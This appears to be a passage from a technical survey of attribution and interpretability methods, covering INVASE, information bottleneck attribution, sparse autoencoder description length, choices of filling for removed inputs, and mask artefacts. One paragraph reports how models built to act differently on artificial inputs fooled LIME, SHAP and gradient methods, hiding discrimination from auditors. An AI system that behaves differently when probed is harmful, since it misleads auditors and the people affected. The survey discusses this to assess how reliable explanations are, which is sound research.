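The gap in loss between predictor and baseline estimates the divergence. According to *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024), INVASE keeps or drops each feature outright by a random draw, and the size of the gap is the selector's feedback on how well the draw worked. The number of features can vary, so an easy input may get a shorter explanation than a hard one, whereas L2X would use ten words for both.

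Whether a control feature appears in an explanation can depend on how the method measures preservation. At (1, 0, 1), the KL divergence is 0.531 bits for the empty selection, 0.168 for {a} and 0 for {a, c}. The INVASE objective is therefore lowest for {a}, which omits c, for any λ between 0.168 and 0.363. Under RDE's squared error with a penalty, {a} was never the only minimum.

The estimated divergence can be negative if the predictor does better with a few features than the baseline does with all of them, even though the true divergence cannot. *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (2021) describes finding such a subset as the goal. That makes sense for building a good predictor, but it is less useful to a hospital that already has a model and wants to know why it gave a particular output.

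### Adding noise inside the network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, keep the trained model and limit the information that passes through it. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), takes the activations R at one layer and replaces them with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the activation is replaced with ε, Gaussian noise with that activation's usual mean and variance. At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged, and at λ = 0 it is replaced entirely by noise. The remaining layers then run on the result, Z.

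For each image, gradient descent looks for the values of λ that minimise

L_CE + βL_I

L_CE is the cross-entropy for the target class, which falls as the model assigns that class a higher probability. L_I measures the information passed, and β sets the weight of this term. The search starts with almost all the information let through and takes ten steps, each on ten noisy copies of the image. Summing the information at each location and resizing the result to match the image gives a heatmap in bits per pixel. A variant, the Readout Bottleneck, trains a second network to predict λ in one pass. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the version that optimises λ separately for each image, which scored better.

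The exact quantity of information is

I(R;Z) = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z))]

P(Z|R) is easy to write down, since it is a Gaussian around the damped activation. P(Z) is the distribution of Z over all inputs, which nobody can compute for a real network. Schulz and colleagues replace it with Q(Z), a Gaussian in which every activation is independent of the others. Writing Q(Z) into the formula splits it into two parts:

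E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] = I(R;Z) + KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The left side is L_I. The last term cannot be negative, so L_I is at least as large as I(R;Z).

The Gaussian assumption makes L_I computable, but the bound holds even if the assumption is wrong. For an activation u standard deviations from its mean, the cost in nats works out as

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²u² − 1]

At λ = 0.5, this is 0.46 bits for an activation at its mean and 1.18 bits for one two standard deviations away, so letting through an unusual activation uses more bits.

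A wrong assumption makes the bound looser. Neighbouring activations are usually correlated, so L_I counts some of the same information several times. The size of this overestimate can vary between layers and networks, so a difference in bits may not reflect a difference in information, although Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing models, inputs and regions. The bound is also an average over inputs, while each heatmap shows the contribution of one image.

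Schulz and colleagues guarantee that a region with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction, but add that the network might still use it when there is no noise. In the three-feature model at (1, 1, 1), for example, a and b are enough to preserve the output, so a bottleneck could replace c with noise and assign it zero bits, even though the model used c. Similarly, a photograph of several dogs contains more evidence than is needed to predict the class "dog", so the optimiser may discard some of it.

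IBA does not exactly preserve the output either. Its cross-entropy loss falls whenever the target class's probability rises, whereas RDE penalises changes in both directions. At the recommended β, the bottleneck raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 0.760 to 0.984 by suppressing evidence against the correct class. For many misclassified images, the heatmap therefore shows what would support the correct class rather than what led to the error. Using the predicted class as the target would help, but the optimiser could still suppress evidence that had made the network less certain.

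The main evaluation compared IBA with ten baselines, on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. One test replaced image tiles with a constant value, once from the most relevant to the least and once in reverse. The score is the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. With 8-pixel tiles, IBA scored 0.582 on VGG-16, against 0.555 for GuidedGrad-CAM, the best alternative. With 14-pixel tiles on ResNet-50, GuidedGrad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 0.577 against 0.571. Schulz and colleagues had used this test to tune IBA's settings, so the small leads are weak evidence of which method is better.

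IBA did far better at locating objects. On 11,849 ImageNet photographs, 62% of its highest-scoring pixels on ResNet-50 fell inside the box around the object, against 47% for the best alternative. This may not show that IBA is more faithful, though. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a locomotive by the train tracks, where a faithful heatmap would score badly. Their test of randomising the network's weights is more relevant to faithfulness. IBA's heatmaps changed considerably once the final layer was random, while those of two other methods stayed similar even with much of the network randomised.

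### Bottlenecks in transformers

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied IBA to language models and reported better results than LIME and integrated gradients on four datasets. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) extended IBA to CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. CLIP has no fixed classes, so the extension, M2IB, uses the caption's representation as the target for the image and the image's representation as the target for the caption.

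The noise can make heatmaps vary slightly between runs, and the result depends on β, which the user has to choose. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) introduced a method that uses neither. A survey, *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), describes it as a deterministic bottleneck controlled by a single scaling factor, with feature scores that provably add up to the mutual information lost. The survey also reports that it improves text interpretability by nearly 59% over earlier methods and speed by 64%. The proof must rest on further assumptions, though, because multiplying activations by a known non-zero factor loses no information in Shannon's sense.

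*TIB* (2026) keeps the noise but learns how much of it to use for each sample, along with the mask. The experiments place the bottleneck at the ninth layer of a CLIP vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. Attention moves information between patches at every layer, so by the ninth layer the activations at one patch's position may contain evidence from anywhere in the image. The bits at that position are then a poor guide to what the patch itself contributed. This problem is milder in convolutional networks.

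Another method builds the restriction into the model from the start. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) contrasts bottlenecks added to a finished network with bottlenecks present during training, which allow analysis under the conditions the model was trained for. A network trained this way has learned to work with limited information, whereas adding a bottleneck later may push a network into states that did not occur in training. But retraining an existing model with a bottleneck changes the model that was to be explained.

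*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) presents another recent method, which starts from a broad distribution of noisy images and gradually narrows it around the actual one. The method credits each pixel with its share of the change in the model's average output as the distribution narrows. These scores are not in bits, but they have a sign, so they distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, which a heatmap of bits cannot do. On ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the method came first or second on every measure the paper reports. The paper does not compare it with IBA, so the results don't show which of the two is better.

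### Bottlenecks for time series

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops TimeX++ for data such as electrocardiograms. This method again selects parts of the input. One network gives each measurement a probability π of being selected, and another generates a realistic series from the selected measurements. The original classifier has to assign the generated series the same class as the original series. Unlike L2X, TimeX++ therefore uses the original model to evaluate its selections.

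However, the generator receives the whole original series along with the mask, so it can pass on information from outside the selection. Penalizing the generator when its output strays from the selected measurements and a random background limits this but does not rule it out.

The measure of information is also doubtful. Zheng and colleagues penalise the KL divergence between the mask's probabilities π and a fixed probability r, and present this as an upper bound on the information that the masked series carries about the original. With r = 0.5, their default for this kind of explanation, the penalty is zero if π is 0.5 everywhere. But about half of the measurements still get through, so the penalty cannot be an upper bound in general. The penalty is also the same, 0.531 bits per measurement, whether π is 0.9 or 0.1, so it doesn't favour shorter explanations.

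In tests where the relevant segments were known, TimeX++ usually matched them better than earlier methods did. On electrocardiograms it scored 0.660 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.472 for its predecessor, TimeX. On real data where the relevant segments were unknown, Zheng and colleagues replaced the 10% of measurements that TimeX++ ranked highest and ran the classifier again. The apparent importance of these measurements depended heavily on what replaced them. For brain recordings from an epilepsy dataset, the classifier scored 0.845 when the replacements were averages and 0.355 when they were zeros. Replacing randomly chosen measurements left the score at about 0.94 in both cases.

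### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply the idea of compression to a model's activations instead of its inputs. An SAE is a small network that translates one layer's activations into a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. An SAE is usually trained to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping the number of active features low.

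Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. They imagine sending the activations to a friend, who receives the active features for each input and, once only, a decoder that turns features back into activations. With enough data the cost of the decoder becomes negligible. The best SAE is the one with the shortest description within a tolerance ε:

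min DL(SAE) such that Loss(x, x̂) < ε

Here x is the original activations and x̂ is their reconstruction. This has the same form as RDE's rate function R(ε), but is measured in bits instead of number of features. The loss can be either the reconstruction error or the increase in the model's prediction loss when x̂ replaces x.

If L₀ of D features are active and each value takes B bits, the description needs at most about

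L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits, because the message has to specify which features are active as well as their values. For one SAE trained on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 65 of 25,000 features are active per token (a word or part of one), and 7 bits per value gives 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula yields about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. The real SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin, and it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

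Counting bits can also discourage pointless features. Suppose two properties, A and B, are independent and each present half the time. An SAE with one feature for each has 1 active feature on average and needs 2 bits. An SAE with separate features for "only A", "only B" and "both" has 0.75 active features on average, so it is sparser by the usual measure. But its three features take 0.811 bits each when sent separately, or 2.43 bits in total. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the feature for "both" would be worth having.

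Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error on handwritten digits. Those with very many features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset, while those with few learned small fragments. The SAE that gave the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes, which seems the most natural way to divide up a digit.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

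An SAE can reconstruct a layer perfectly without revealing anything about how the model uses it. For example, one layer of a network might contain the bits a, b and c, from which later layers compute the output of the three-feature model. An SAE with one feature per bit would have zero reconstruction error and use 3 bits. Both values would be the same if the later layers used only a, or ignored all three bits, because neither value depends on the later layers.

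Reconstruction error weights each direction in the activations by its variance, not by its effect on the output. An SAE that captures 93% of the variance may therefore miss a small signal that the model relies on.

Measuring the change in the model's prediction loss is better, since it tests whether the reconstruction contains the information later layers use. But it tests all the features together. The SAE with features for A and B and the one with features for "only A", "only B" and "both" produce identical reconstructions and so have identical effects on the model, which means neither kind of loss can show which set of features is closer to the one the model uses. Finding out whether a particular feature matters requires changing that feature alone and observing the output.

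Ayonrinde and colleagues don't guarantee that an SAE finds the true factors behind the activations, and in a longer version of *Interpretability as Compression*, they say that features should be causally relevant to later computation. A person or another model still has to describe each feature in words, which can introduce further errors.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's. Reproducing a layer closely is not enough for an SAE to meet the stricter requirement, because the SAE receives that layer's activations as input, while a step-by-step explanation would have to derive them from earlier steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi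 also point out that compressing something is not the same as explaining it, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

The table sets these methods beside RDE. For L2X and INVASE, "distortion" means the prediction loss that they minimise.

| Method | Rate | Distortion | Whose output the method tries to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | Number of selected features, or sum of mask weights | Half the expected squared change in the output | The model's, on inputs with random filling |
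| L2X | Number of selected features, fixed at k | Log loss when predicting the model's output from the selection | The model's, but a second network makes the predictions |
| INVASE | Number of selected features, with a penalty λ for each | Gap in loss between the predictor and the baseline | No existing model's: the predictor learns the true labels |
| IBA | Upper bound on the information passing through one layer | Cross-entropy for the target class | The model's, on noisy activations, though the target probability may rise |
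| TimeX++ | KL divergence of the mask's probabilities from r | Disagreement with the original class | The model's, on generated series |
| SAE with shortest description | Bits needed to send the active features | Reconstruction error, or increase in the model's prediction loss | No output with reconstruction error; the model's predictive performance with prediction loss |

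## Choosing what replaces the removed input

Most classifiers need a complete input, so a method that removes features has to put something in their place. RDE draws the replacements from a filling distribution, and the distortion depends on which distribution is chosen. One model can therefore have different, correctly computed explanations for the same input.

### One input, four fillings

In the three-feature model at (1, 0, 1), the distortion of {a} is 0.32 times the probability that the replacements for b and c are both 0. With independent fair bits, that probability is 1/4, so the distortion is 0.08.

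Now suppose b and c are correlated in the data. Each still equals 1 in half of the inputs, but they differ in nine inputs out of ten. Both are 0 in only one input out of twenty, so a filling that reproduces the correlation gives a distortion of 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.016. At a tolerance of 0.05, the explanation changes from {a, c} to {a}, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

Constant replacements give different results again:

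| Replacement for removed bits | Distortion of {a} | Smallest selection with a distortion of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.32 | {a, c} |
| All ones | 0 | nothing |
| Independent fair bits | 0.08 | {a, c} |
| Fair bits, with b and c different nine times in ten | 0.016 | {a} |

Filling with ones changes the input to (1, 1, 1), whose output is also 0.9, so even the empty selection has no distortion. The definition of distortion does not determine which row of the table is right.

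The replacements can also depend on what the explanation keeps. With the correlated filling, keeping b = 0 makes 1 the likely replacement for c. Kolek and colleagues allow for this by defining a separate distribution for every mask.

### Constants and noise

Replacing removed features with a constant shows only what the model would output if those features had that particular value. This is useful when the value means something, such as a drug dose of zero, but it fails when the constant is itself evidence. A black patch may suggest a night scene, and in the brain recordings that TimeX++ was used to explain, replacing features with zeros lowered the classifier's score far more than replacing them with averages did. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue that a fixed background value suits only simple images with a static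 background, such as MNIST digits.

Some methods replace the removed region with a blurred copy of it. This roughly tests whether the model needs the fine detail in that region. But blurring leaves the large shapes and colours in place, so the model may still recognise the object the method was supposed to remove.

Replacing the removed features with independent noise tests whether the output stays the same when each of them varies separately. This is the right test if the features are independent, as in the original three-feature model. Pixels in a photograph are not independent, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Noise around a piece of plain background can therefore make its outline visible as a new shape.

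Drawing each replacement from the values that occur in the data, as Zorro does, makes each value realistic, but the combination may still be unrealistic. For example, a patient's record could end up with both a pregnancy and an age of 80.

Independent noise is worth tolerating partly because it makes the calculation manageable. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2024) cites a 2022 proof that, for neural networks, one can't do much better than either assumed density filtering, which RDE uses, or random sampling.

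Noise can also replace parts of a different representation of the image. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShearletX, which describes an image as a sum of shearlets, small elongated patterns at many scales and angles that represent edges efficiently. ShearletX keeps some of the shearlet coefficients and replaces the others with noise that matches the coefficients' mean and variance. It searches for a mask that keeps the class probability high, with penalties on the size of the mask and on how much of the picture remains.

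The question is now which edges, textures and smooth areas are enough for the classification when the others vary at random. This is closer to how people describe pictures than pixels are. The filled images are still unnatural, as the ShearletX paper acknowledges. The explanation may also show an object in the wrong colour if the classifier did not need the right one, which could confuse a reader who does not know this.

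### Real examples and generated ones

The most direct way to get natural replacements is to use real inputs that share the selected values. For a model Φ, an input x and a selection S, one averages the model's output over them:

E[Φ(y) | y_S = x_S]

Filling in the removed values from real inputs that match the selection shows a user what the model typically outputs when it receives the selected values in practice. This requires no assumption about which features are independent, but enough matching inputs can be hard to find. If a selection fixes 20 independent fair bits, only about one input in a million matches it. Wäldchen and colleagues say that the model's typical output can be measured this way for small features of MNIST digits, but that in more complex data a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably occur only once.

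Chang and colleagues therefore train a generative model to invent the missing matches. If r is the removed region and x_∖r is the rest of the image, they want the average

p(class | x_∖r) = E[p(class | x_∖r, x_r)]

where the content x_r of the removed region comes from the distribution of natural images, given the rest. A generator approximates that distribution. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5. At each step it draws a batch of masks, fills the gaps with the generator, runs the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. One image takes about a minute on a single graphics processor.

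Chang and colleagues compared six fillings within this method. Three simple ones were the average colour, a blurred copy and random colours. They classed the other three as generative: the average of the surrounding pixels that had not been removed, a variational autoencoder, and an image-completion network called CA-GAN. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, the maps computed with CA-GAN had the smallest share of their area outside the box around the object. As with IBA's heatmaps, this does not necessarily make them more faithful.

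A second test removed pixels in order of importance from 1,533 images and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. CA-GAN again did best, needing the fewest pixels. But the test also used CA-GAN to fill the gaps, which Chang and colleagues admit may have favoured the version that had used it from the start. They point out that the other two generative fillings also beat the simple ones. But one of those two is just an average over a 15-by-15 window, so some of the benefit may come from matching the colours around a gap rather than producing a convincing picture.

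How much the filling matters also depends on what the search looks for. Chang and colleagues searched for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, and separately for the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own. The first search produced more artefacts, especially with the average-colour filling. They suspect that lowering the score is too easy, because any change that makes one of the 999 other classes more likely lowers it.

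Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took three existing explanation methods and changed only what replaced the removed input, using a generator instead of the usual blur, noise or grey. All three methods improved on tests of object location, deletion and saliency, and their results depended less on the user's settings. The improvement held for two datasets and two pairs of classifier and generator. The greater stability may be the most useful result, since people rarely have a principled reason to choose one setting over another.

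Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020) brought generative filling to RDE in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, which includes the instrument and radio-map experiments described earlier. For the instruments, they trained a generator to complete a note from any random part of it, alongside a second network trained to distinguish its completions from real notes. The generator had not fully converged after 200 rounds of training, but they considered its output satisfactory.

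In the radio map example, the filling determined what kind of error the explanation had to correct, and therefore which evidence it favoured. When Heiß and colleagues set the removed measurements to zero, adding measurements back usually strengthened the predicted signal, so the search favoured those that brighten the map. When they filled in the measurements with a second model, which knew only the buildings that the explanation had kept, the signal started out too strong because too few buildings blocked it. The search then favoured measurements and buildings that darken the map.

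### The case against unnatural inputs

Training constrains a model's outputs on inputs like those it was trained on, but not on a photograph in which most pixels have been replaced with noise. Heiß and colleagues argue that if the output changes on such an image, it is hard to attribute the change to the missing features, because the image may lie in a region where the model never developed a useful decision boundary. An explanation based on many such images could accurately describe behaviour that never occurs in use.

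A lender could also exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but switches to a harmless rule whenever the input looks artificial. Most queries from LIME and KernelSHAP would then trigger the harmless rule, so the explanation would describe that rule. Wäldchen and colleagues report that Slack and others fooled LIME and SHAP in 2020 with a classifier that behaves differently away from the data. They also cite work from 2019 and 2020 in which researchers changed a model's relevance scores almost arbitrarily while keeping its outputs on real data the same. This affected methods including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, and the researchers showed how it could hide discrimination.

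These demonstrations are strong evidence that such explanations are unreliable when a model's builder wants to mislead an auditor. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, which nobody designed to behave strangely on altered inputs. But even an honest developer usually can't rule out such behaviour, because standard accuracy tests contain only natural inputs.

### The case against natural inputs

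Generative filling has the opposite problem, because a good generator can restore the evidence that the method removed. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a faulty classifier that recognises ships by the water around them. If the method keeps the ship and removes the water, the generator paints the water back, because ships in the training photographs are always on water. The classifier then still returns "ship", so the ship appears to be sufficient even though the classifier ignores it.

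Kolek and colleagues chose noise as the replacement in ShearletX because, if a generator fills in a relevant part of the input well, the explanation may leave that part out and become hard to interpret.

The correlated version of the three-feature model has the same problem. Suppose an explanation of (1, 0, 1) keeps a and b but not c. With independent filling, the distortion was 0.16. With correlated filling, b = 0 makes c = 1 nine times out of ten, and the distortion is only 0.032. At a tolerance of 0.05, the control feature c looks unnecessary because b predicts it well enough, even though the model still reads c for every input.

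A better generator would not help here, because the more accurately it learns the correlation, the more reliably it restores the missing feature. Wäldchen and colleagues add that a generator trained on the same data as the classifier may learn the same biases. If most horse pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's tag, for example, the generator will add the tag to a picture of a horse. A classifier that relies only on the tag will then appear to recognise horses, which hides the kind of failure most worth finding.

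Natural data cannot always show which inputs a model uses. If patient records list weight in both kilograms and pounds, a model that reads the kilogram column and one that reads the pound column can give the same output for every possible patient. Their outputs can then differ only on an impossible record, such as one listing 80 kilograms and 100 pounds, so finding out which column a model reads requires testing it on some unnatural inputs.

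It seems best to treat the two kinds of filling as tests of different claims. Natural filling better predicts what the model will output on data like its training data, but it is a poor way to tell which of several correlated features the model depends on. This matters most when the correlation may break, as when the ship classifier is given an image of a ship in dry dock. If an explanation passes with natural filling and fails with noise, the generator may have restored a feature the model depends on, or the noise may have disrupted the model. A useful next step is to test the model on a realistic input that breaks the suspected correlation, such as an image of a ship on land.

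### How good is the generator?

Even someone interested only in natural inputs has to trust the generator. Wäldchen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no approach yet provided a bound on the quality of the distributions these generators learn. Without such a bound, a distortion or conditional entropy computed with a generator is an estimate with an unknown error.

The error is hard to measure because matching inputs are scarce, which is also why the generator was needed. If a large part of an image occurs only once in the data, the generated completions can be compared with only one real completion. The second network that Heiß and colleagues trained to spot generated notes tests whether completions look real, but not whether they occur with the right probabilities, as the average in the formula requires. A generator that always painted ships on calm water could produce realistic pictures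 and still give the wrong distortion. Chang and colleagues found that their autoencoder worked better when they used its average prediction instead of drawing samples, so that version did not represent the spread of possible completions.

### Training the model on the fillings

Another option is to change the model so that the replacement is a normal input for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness, which is relative to a set of interventions, such as replacing any one word with a blank, and to a tolerance ξ. An explanation that assigns scores is faithful if it meets two conditions.

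The first, agreement, is that the scores predict what the interventions do. If Δ is the observed change in the model's score for its output and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

The prediction must come from the explanation alone, without running the model on the altered input. The second condition, validity, requires training to have covered the altered inputs, either directly or through a term in the training objective that deals with them.

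Agreement depends heavily on which interventions are in the set. In the three-feature model at (1, 0, 1), with zeros as replacements and changes measured in probability, removing a alone lowers the output by 0.8, and so does removing c alone. Scores of 0.8 for a, 0 for b and 0.8 for c therefore match the effects of single removals exactly. But adding the scores for a and c gives a predicted fall of 1.6 when both are removed, while the actual fall is 0.8.

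An altered input can be valid without looking natural, because a model can learn during training what a blank means. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to fill in randomly chosen words that had been replaced with a special mask token, so it learned to treat the token as a sign of missing information. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary language models, which learn only to predict the next word, have no equivalent. When they later trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, they also masked words in the user's instructions, so that the model would have practised on instructions with missing words.

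Replacing a word with a mask token avoids having a separate generator put the evidence back, but a model trained to predict masked words can restore some of it itself. If "ship" is still in the sentence, the model may infer "water" behind the mask, and masking "water" would then have little effect on the model's output.

The method that Madsen and colleagues use to score input words also does not fully meet their own condition. They apply integrated gradients, which averages the gradient of the output along a path from the numerical representation of the mask token to that of the actual word. Masking replaces whole words, so training with it covers the two ends of this path but not the blends in between, although they say that the model was trained on the states along the path.

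The measurements of Steerling-8B mostly concern a different kind of explanation. The model also has a layer of concepts, some with human-readable labels. The score of each output word is the sum of these concepts' contributions and a remainder, so changing one contribution changes the score by exactly the same amount. After the final stage of training, concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions, up from 85% after the first stage. That figure includes concepts the model learned without labels, so it isn't the share that a person could understand. A language model that judged whether the labelled concepts promoted fitting words gave them an average of 3.81 out of 5. A measure of overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 in the final stage, which makes their contributions harder to separate. None of these measurements compares the scores of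 input words with the effect of masking those words.

The closest thing to a test of validity is a steering experiment, which pushes the model's internal state towards a concept while it writes. After the first stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however hard Madsen and colleagues pushed. They attribute this to the model never having been pushed this way in training. They then compared two further training runs that differed only in whether the model was trained to respond to pushes. On a scale from 0 to 2, this training raised the presence of the intended concept from 1.208 to 1.244 and the quality of the text from 0.989 to 1.139. The improvement was mainly in quality, which fits the idea that models handle an intervention better once they have been trained on it. But the experiment changed the model's internal state, so it shows little about removing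 input words.

Covering more altered inputs in training can also make a model perform worse. Madsen and colleagues gradually increased the share of masked words during the first stage, reaching an average of 80% by the end. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall when about half the words were masked. In a later comparison, the score was 0.416 after training with a uniform mix of masking levels and 0.280 after continued heavy masking. Auditors have a more basic problem, because a model already in use may never have been trained on masked inputs, and retraining would change the model they are trying to audit.

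## Detecting invented patterns in image explanations

Both the filling and the mask can introduce unnatural patterns into an explanation. Gradient descent can arrange the mask's weights for neighbouring pixels into shapes that are not in the photograph.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels of plain sky each have a brightness of 0.8, and the grey filling has a brightness of 0.4. If the mask weights are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the pixels become 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The mask has created stripes that are in neither the photograph nor the filling, even though every brightness value comes from one of them.

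A search for the smallest part of an image that preserves a class c typically maximises

E[Φ_c(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ u)] − λ‖m‖₁

where Φ_c is the probability of the class, m is the mask and u is the filling. The probability may stay high because the mask kept the right object or because the mask drew something that resembles it, and the objective is the same either way. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 mask weights, and the gradient indicates how to change each of them to make the class more probable. People who design adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, use much the same information.

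The three-feature model shows a simple version of the problem. For the input (1, 0, 0), the output is 0.1, because c = 0 makes it depend on b, which is 0. If removed features are replaced with ones, removing c gives (1, 0, 1), and the output rises to 0.9. A search that maximises the probability of Y = 1 gains 0.8 by removing c, though the input contains no evidence for Y = 1.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, were the first to report artefacts of this kind in mask explanations. They searched for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score, so their artefacts lowered the score instead of raising it. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. In another, it left a pole intact and added sharp shapes to the sky.

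A mask optimised to keep the network's score high can itself create an image of the object. In their ShearletX paper, Kolek and colleagues show a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a barn. Applying an unconstrained pixel mask to it produced an artificial barn with many edges that are not in the photograph. The resulting picture therefore does not show the part of the photograph that the network relied on.

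Fong and Vedaldi note that artefacts are still informative, since they explain part of the network's behaviour. The artificial barn, for example, shows a pattern that the network classifies as a barn. But it does little to explain why the network gave this answer for this photograph, which is what the reader wanted to know.

### Smooth masks and what they lose

Fong and Vedaldi made it harder for the optimisation to produce a mask with invented patterns. They optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 weights, enlarged it eightfold in each direction and blurred it, which leaves 784 adjustable numbers for an image of about 50,000 pixels. They also shifted the image at random by up to three pixels during the search, so that the mask could not depend on exact alignment. They added a penalty on total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring weights. The weights 1, 0, 1, 0 have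 three such differences and 1, 1, 0, 0 has only one, so stripes are penalised more than a single block.

In most cases, the filling was a blurred copy of the image. This also helps avoid invented patterns, because a blurred copy of plain sky is still plain sky, and blending the two cannot produce stripes. Constant and noisy fillings can create sharp contrasts much more easily.

Fong and Vedaldi checked whether the masks still depended on fine patterns by blurring them further, thresholding them into plain black-and-white shapes, and applying these to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The class score fell quickly whether they replaced the covered region with a constant, noise or blur. This is a good general test for artefacts, because an effect that persists with both a cruder mask and a different filling probably didn't come from the details of either.

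*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) still emphasises smoothness, on the grounds that an unrestricted search for small changes with large effects usually finds adversarial ones. In this later method, the user sets the mask's size directly, as a percentage of the image.

Smooth masks have trouble with small objects. In a test on about 20,000 photographs, the highest point of Fong and Vedaldi's heatmaps landed on the right object 37% of the time, compared with 51% for the best method. Fong and Vedaldi had noticed that their heatmaps were poor when objects were very small, and attributed this to the penalties on the mask's size and variation. A much simpler method, which slides a soft blurred disc over the image and records how far the score falls, reached 45%, so the blur itself was probably not the cause.

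A smooth mask also cannot separate a fine pattern from what surrounds or overlaps it. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask that keeps the strings also keeps the child behind them, so the reader can't tell whether the network needed the child. Kolek and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only ShearletX isolated the harp, which suggests that the network can recognise a harp without a player.

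### Masking wavelets instead of pixels

Another way to prevent stripes in the sky is to mask wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet is a short ripple at one place and one scale, and its coefficient measures how strongly the image changes there. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, stores two neighbouring pixels p and q as their average, (p + q)/2, and half their difference, (p − q)/2, then does the same with the averages. In a plain sky every difference is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any mask weight, so masking can darken the sky evenly but cannot add stripes to it.

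Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, use this representation for CartoonX, which applies RDE to wavelet coefficients. With h for the coefficients of the image x, s for the mask, v for random noise and f for the step that turns coefficients back into an image, CartoonX minimises

E[(Φ_c(x) − Φ_c(f(s ⊙ h + (1 − s) ⊙ v)))²] + λ‖s‖₁

The noise has the same mean and variance as the image's own coefficients at each scale. Kolek and colleagues tried other measures of distortion, including the KL divergence, and found no significant effect on the explanation. (In the three-feature model the choice did matter, since it decided whether the control feature appeared.)

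A few coarse coefficients can fill a large area with smoothly varying grey, but sharp detail takes many fine ones. Because CartoonX penalises every coefficient it keeps, sharp detail should remain only where the classification depends on it. In a photograph that the network labelled "sports car", for instance, CartoonX kept the car sharp and blurred a nearby SUV and some dogs.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, CartoonX needed fewer coefficients to reach a low distortion than pixel-based methods needed pixels. Like RDE and Zorro, CartoonX was scored on the quantity it optimises. However, in a control that kept coefficients or pixels in random order, wavelets did no better than pixels, so the advantage does not come from the wavelets alone.

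The blurred areas are a weakness of CartoonX. They cost so few coefficients that a reader cannot be sure whether the classifier needs them or the search simply had little reason to remove them. ShearletX adds a second penalty to deal with this. It maximises

E[Φ_c(SH⁻¹(m ⊙ SH(x) + (1 − m) ⊙ u))] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖SH⁻¹(m ⊙ SH(x))‖₁

SH is the shearlet transform and SH⁻¹ turns shearlet coefficients back into an image. The last term, the spatial penalty, adds up the pixel values of the explanation, so a large grey area is heavily penalised even if it takes only a few coefficients to produce. Kolek and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 2.

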